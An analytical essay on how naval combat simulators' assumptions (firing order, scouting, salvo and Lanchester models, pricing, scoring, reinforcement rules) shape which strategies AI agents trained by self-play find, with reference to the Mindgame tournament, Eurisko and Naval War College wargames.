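The Mindgame tournament, scheduled for 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, pits people against an AI opponent in Command Professional Edition, a much more detailed simulator of modern warfare. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, reports that the games take place online through Marine Corps University and include battles with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. Active and reserve service members, government civilians and defence contractors could apply.

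The AI comes from a company called Strategy Robot. The organisers say it uses game theory to generate and compare possible courses of action, anticipates what its opponent will do, and changes its plan as the game unfolds, rather than following a script. This description of the design was published before the tournament began, so it isn't evidence of how well the AI plays.

The human players will also be able to discuss their games with a language model, which uses the game data to point out strengths and weaknesses. Over four months, they may find flaws in the AI that nobody would notice in a single game, as Go players did with KataGo. If the AI changes plans during a game but doesn't learn between games, the players would face the same opponent throughout, so their results over time would be more informative than one overall win rate. If people won more often in March than in December,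 they might have found a weakness, or they might have become better at using the software.

The organisers are offering prizes to the top performers, which could encourage people to look for quirks in the simulator. Some tactics that beat the AI may then be ones no commander would use at sea.

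## Which assumptions of a simulator decide how many strategies survive?

The rules of combat can create or remove strategic diversity before any agent starts to train. In the three-fleet game, both sides fire at the same time. If Light always fired first instead, perhaps because its ships are harder to find, its 17 shots would destroy 85% of Attack. The remaining 15% would fire 2.7 shots, and Light's interceptors would stop them all. Light would then beat Attack by 85 points instead of losing by 15, and it would still beat Guard by 5. The three fleets would no longer beat each other in a circle, and no training method could restore that circle, because Light would be the best response to every fleet.

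Light needs to fire first in only 15% of its battles with Attack to break even, if the two fleets fire at the same time in the rest. A designer could therefore remove the circle without noticing, by giving small ships slightly better radar.

### Scouting and the first shot

The table shows the same calculation for other changes. Each margin is for the fleet named first, and the last column gives the equilibrium shares of Attack, Guard and Light.

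| Assumption | Guard against Attack | Light against Guard | Attack against Light | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fire together | +20 | +5 | +15 | 12.5% / 37.5% / 50% |
| Light fires first | +20 | +5 | −85 | Light every time |
| Guard fires first | +30 | +5 | +15 | 10% / 30% / 60% |
| Attack fires first | +17 | +5 | +100 | 4% / 82% / 14% |
| Interceptors 10% less effective | +12 | +8 | +15 | 23% / 43% / 34% |
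| 10% of all shots badly aimed | +26 | 0 | +8.5 | Guard every time is safe |

Light's win over Guard is the easiest to overturn because it depends on one missile out of 17. If every fleet loses 6% of its shots to poor targeting, that missile no longer gets through.

The last two rows use an extension of the salvo model by Hughes. He multiplies a fleet's shots by a number between 0 and 1 for its scouting, meaning how well it finds and tracks the enemy. Another such number, for alertness, reduces its interceptions:

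share of a fleet lost = (enemy scouting × enemy shots − own alertness × own interceptions) / hits the fleet can absorb

Treating bad aim as a fixed 10% loss is also an assumption. Suppose instead that each missile independently has a 10% chance of missing. In about one battle in six, all 17 of Light's shots are then accurate and one hits Guard. Guard never hits Light, so Light wins by 0.8 points on average and the circle returns, even though the average number of accurate shots hasn't changed. Armstrong compared versions of the salvo model with and without chance in *A stochastic salvo model for naval surface combat*. The average number of surviving ships was usually similar, but he found that this average can be highly misleading about which outcomes are likely.

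Hughes illustrates the value of striking first with the carrier battles of 1942, in which one carrier's aircraft could put about one enemy carrier out of action. If three carriers face two and strike first, they win without loss. If the two strike first, only one of the three is left to face them. If both sides strike at once, the larger side wins with only one carrier left. *The salvo combat model with a sequential exchange of fire* (Armstrong, 2014) applies a similar model to the Battle of the Coral Sea. Its results suggest that striking first would have helped the American force more than an extra carrier.

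Timothy Smith's 1991 thesis, which Hughes summarises, applied the salvo model to a problem much like GhostPlay's, in which a single frigate escorts tankers past fast attack craft. The figures are secret, but the main conclusion was that the frigate must find the boats first, using helicopters or another reliable search system, and then strike very effectively before they attack. This result from a different model supports GhostPlay's finding about early attack, and adds the condition that the frigate must be able to find and hit the boats in time.

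Hidden positions can matter even more than the order of fire. Armstrong's *Salvo Combat With Area Fire* describes a study of ships fighting missile launchers on trucks ashore. The launchers had no interceptors and could absorb little damage, but they were partly concealed. Suppose a ship has 12 accurate shots and there are 6 launchers among 60 possible sites. If the ship can see the launchers, it has two shots for each, but if it can't and fires at 12 different sites, it hits 1.2 launchers on average.

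Agents trained in a simulator that shows every unit to both sides have no reason to hide, use decoys or switch off a radar that gives away their position, so those tactics will never appear in the population, however large it is.

### Lanchester's square law

Missiles arrive in a few large salvos, while guns wear the enemy down gradually. Lanchester's square law is the usual model for gunfire. Chase derived it in 1902, and Frederick Lanchester and M. Osipov independently rediscovered it during the First World War.

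Let A and B be the numbers of ships still fighting. Each A ship puts a enemy ships out of action per minute, and each B ship puts b out of action. Then

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Multiplying the first equation by aA and the second by bB makes both right-hand sides equal to −abAB. So aA × dA/dt = bB × dB/dt, which means that

aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle.

If this quantity is positive, side A still has ships when side B has none. The number of ships is squared because extra ships both add firepower and give the enemy more to destroy. The law assumes that every ship can fire at every enemy ship, and that ships switch targets as soon as their current target is out of action.

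When three carriers fight two of equal quality, the law predicts that the larger side will have √(9 − 4) = 2.24 carriers left. That is a loss of 0.76, compared with two in the salvo exchange above. The loss is smaller under gradual fire because the weaker side loses ships before it has done most of its damage, whereas in a salvo exchange all its ships fire before any are sunk.

The two models also differ in whether they allow circles. In Chase's version, a fleet's fighting strength is its total firepower multiplied by the total damage it can absorb. Every fleet gets one number, and the larger number always wins, so strategies can't beat one another in a circle. If the three fleets fought with guns and nobody could intercept a shell, their strengths would be:

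- Attack: 18 × 20 = 360
- Light: 17 × 12 = 204
- Guard: 6 × 20 = 120

Attack would beat both of the others, and the money spent on Guard's interceptors would be wasted. In the salvo model, an interceptor's value depends on how many missiles the enemy fires, and this makes a circle possible. Circles can return under gradual fire if a fleet has several types of ship that are effective against different targets.

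### What the law suggests about Eurisko's fleet

Eurisko's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, and its first opponent had 20. By the square law, the fight would be even if each of the 20 ships had (96/20)² ≈ 23 times a Eurisko ship's firepower multiplied by its ability to absorb damage. Having 4.8 times as much of each would be enough.

Both sides had the same budget, so the opponent's ships also cost about 4.8 times as much on average. If firepower and toughness had risen in proportion to price, the fleets would have been equally strong, so the number of ships alone doesn't explain the victory. Under Traveller's rules, expensive ships must have provided less fighting strength for their price than cheap ones.

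The battle record fits this. In the first round, the opponent's 20 ships destroyed 15 of Eurisko's 96, or 0.75 each, while Eurisko's ships destroyed 5, or 0.052 each. Each opposing ship was therefore about 14 times as effective, well short of 23 times. If only Eurisko's 75 main ships were firing, the 14 becomes 11 and the 23 becomes 14, which leads to the same conclusion.

The law only approximates this game, because Traveller's fleets fire in rounds, mix ship types, and take damage under detailed rules that a constant rate doesn't capture. With the first-round rates, the law predicts that Eurisko would finish with about 59 ships, or 55 if the specialists stayed out of the fighting. Eurisko had 46 when one enemy ship was left.

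The advantage of numbers in Traveller may partly reflect real naval combat. Hughes cites Richard Humphrey, who analyzed Second World War damage and found that large ships could absorb more hits than small ones, but far fewer than their extra size would suggest. This supports buying more ships, but it doesn't support building a fleet of 75 slow ones from asteroids.

### Prices, damage and scoring

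A naval simulator with the wrong price for a missile defence system could produce a single dominant fleet even if its physics were perfect. In the three-fleet game, for example, an interception costs 0.75. If it cost 1.1 and we shrank Guard and Light to fit the old budget, Guard would have only 5 shots, 13.2 interceptions and 16.5 hits. Attack would then beat Guard by 4 points and Light by 21, so Attack would be the best choice.

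**Damage between battles.** Attack loses 85% of its strength when it beats Light. If it had to fight again without repairs, any of the three fleets could defeat it. The Traveller tournament restored every fleet after each battle, and a player in the forum thread *What is a Safari Ship?* argues that this allowed Eurisko to ignore endurance. He suggests making the survivors travel to another star system before the next round. Fleets that had discarded their fuel tanks to fight the first battle would then forfeit the second.

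We can use the square law to check how much repairs mattered. Without repairs, Eurisko's 46 remaining ships could have held off 20 fresh ones only if each fresh ship was at most (46/20)² = 5.3 times as effective as one of Eurisko's. The first opponent's ships were about 14 times as effective, so Eurisko would probably have lost its second battle unless the next opponent had also arrived badly damaged.

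**Missing weapons.** Leaving out a weapon can remove a good strategy or let a bad one survive. GhostPlay's frigate, which has no missiles, may be an example of the first. Hughes warns that the salvo model undervalues toughness because toughness also helps against mines and torpedoes, which the model omits. Suppose every fleet takes three torpedo hits before the missile exchange. Light can absorb only 12 hits, so it loses a quarter of its strength, while the other two fleets lose 15%. Light's weakened salvo can no longer get past Guard's interceptors, and Guard beats both rivals.

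**Scoring.** If a battle counts only as a win or a loss, choosing among the three fleets becomes ordinary rock-paper-scissors, and at equilibrium a commander sends each a third of the time. Light's share falls from a half to a third, although the battles play out exactly as before. If a win requires putting the whole enemy fleet out of action, only Attack can win, and only against Light. All other battles are draws, so a commander might as well always send Attack.

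When attacker and defender have different forces, the designer can largely decide who wins by making one side too weak, as happened with the weakened frigate in the 2009 MANA study. Neither side then gains much from varying its tactics.

### When more troops make things worse

Some combat models are so sensitive that small changes reverse the result. A model is non-monotonic if giving one side more capability can make its result worse. *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa, 1991) showed that this can be widespread even in a simple model when commanders decide on reinforcements according to the state of the battle.

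Vinyard (2001), in *Reducing non-monotonicities in combat models*, gives the full rules of their example. A large red force fights a smaller but more effective blue one:

| | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Losses per step | 1 for every 2,048 red troops | 1 for every 512 blue troops |
| Calls for reinforcements | If red has at least 4 times as many troops, or blue is below 80% of its starting strength | If red has at most 2.5 times as many troops, or is below 80% of its starting strength |
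| Withdraws | If red has at least 10 times as many troops, or blue is below 70% | If red has at most 1.5 times as many troops, or is below 70% |

Each side can call up to five groups of 300 troops, and each group arrives 70 steps after the call. The model has no randomness, so the same starting numbers always give the same winner.

If blue starts with 900 troops, red wins once it has about 2,800, and keeps winning as its force grows, as one would expect. But if blue starts with 450 and red's force grows from 700 to 1,800, the winner changes back and forth many times. A few extra troops can change when a side crosses the threshold that triggers its reinforcements. If the reinforcements arrive later as a result, the delay can outweigh the benefit of the extra troops. Dewar and colleagues linked the reversals to chaos, in which tiny initial differences grow until they change the outcome.

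Vinyard describes how other analysts disagreed about the remedy. Louer recommended varying the inputs and randomizing the decision thresholds. Allen, Gillogly and Dewar replied with an example in which random thresholds made the reversals worse. Cooper objected that other rules in their example prevented the random thresholds from having any effect. He also found that, in the cases he examined, the reversals disappeared if commanders counted their reserves before deciding to withdraw. Huber and Tolk largely eliminated the reversals by basing decisions on the mission instead of fixed thresholds.

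Lucas (1997), in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models*, concluded that the effect of randomness depends on where one adds it and how much. Vinyard's much larger search supports him. Each of its 144 maps of the results varied one pair of inputs, and 78 contained reversals. Making the loss rates random reduced non-monotonicity by a factor of about 10,000 on average, but some other combinations of random inputs increased it about a hundredfold.

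Cooper's result suggests that the scripted commanders caused much of the problem. With perfect play in a zero-sum game, extra troops can't hurt a side that can leave them out of the battle. Learned policies could therefore remove some of these reversals, but they don't play perfectly, and chaotic results would make learning harder. Two almost identical tactics might get opposite results for no reason a naval officer would recognise. A table of results between such tactics could contain many cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and a measure of response diversity would count them as strategic variety.

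### Testing whether a tactic depends on the simulator

The check that takes the least effort is to keep the trained policies and replay their battles with slightly different inputs. If a 5% change in missile accuracy reverses who beats whom, the original ranking is weak evidence about tactics. The inputs should be changed together as well as separately, because two changes that are harmless alone may matter in combination. The three-fleet circle would do badly in this test, because a 6% loss of accurate shots breaks it if the loss is the same in every battle.

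A policy can fail after the rules change only because it has had no practice under the new ones, so researchers should retrain agents under each set of rules. Eurisko's switch from armour to speed under the 1982 rules is a rare example of such a test. A proper experiment would also repeat the training several times under the old rules, because a difference due to luck in training could otherwise look like an effect of the new rules.

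Adding new opponents tests a different weakness, which is that a cycle among three strategies may disappear once there is a fourth, as it does with the blended fleet. The new opponents should include exploiters, scripts by naval officers and, if possible, human players. They should also have options that the original agents never tried, such as staying out of range.

In cross-play, agents from separate training runs play each other. Suppose blue saves the tanker in 60% of battles against the red it trained with, but only 30% against red from another run. Blue may have learned the habits of one opponent, or the two reds may use different tactics that require different responses. Training a new blue against both reds would help distinguish these explanations. If the new blue can save the tanker in 60% of battles against each red without being told which one it faces, the first blue did worse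 because it had trained against only one of them.

Agents can pass all these tests and still depend on an assumption that every version of the simulator shares. Testing them in a second simulator can partly address this. Hughes describes a 1990 thesis by Jeffrey Cares that compared the salvo model with a more detailed naval wargame over 275 battles. Most of the large differences arose because several ships fired at the same target and larger fleets wasted missiles on enemies already out of action. Since the salvo model spreads shots evenly, a tactic that depends on dividing targets perfectly among ships might work in it but fail in the wargame.

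Real data are the strongest check on a simulator, though they go out of date. Hughes's rule that one carrier's aircraft disable one enemy carrier worked for 1942. By the Battle of the Philippine Sea in 1944, American fighters and anti-aircraft guns had improved so much that he had to subtract their effect explicitly. In *Statistical Mechanics of Combat and Extensions*, Ingber (1993) argues that analysts need to compare large computer models with data from military exercises. Exercises involve real crews and sensors, but nobody fires live missiles at the ships, and a navy can't repeat an exercise thousands of times. Exercises are better for checking how quickly ships find one another than how many missiles get through.

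### Human judgement in Global 21

Even a wargame with human players needs rules for deciding who hits whom. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, by Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, describes how the US Naval War College handled this in Global 21, the largest wargame in the college's history. More than 700 people took part over nine 20-hour days.

In the college's traditional games, players write orders and then wait. Adjudicators act as competent junior commanders for both sides and carry out the orders. Experts then decide the results of combat, and the next turn begins. Global 21 added a set of simulation tools called Virtual Wizard, which helped determine whether forces could find and track some of the ships. The adjudicators could respond while the simulation ran, and a few players stayed on duty to make tactical decisions.

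The adjudicators' decisions are assumptions too, much like the thresholds in the RAND example. If adjudicators always have a damaged ship withdraw, a plan that depends on frightening the enemy away will look better than it should. But an adjudicator can also reject an absurd result. Self-play usually has no adjudicator, so an agent can exploit the same loophole millions of times before a person sees it.

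Compton and colleagues warn that the technology can start to determine how the game is designed. If a model takes an hour to run, designers may arrange the turns around that hour. This pressure is stronger in self-play, which needs a simulator fast enough to run a huge number of battles. To speed it up, designers may leave out searching, repairs or damaged communications, which rules out every tactic that depends on them before training begins.
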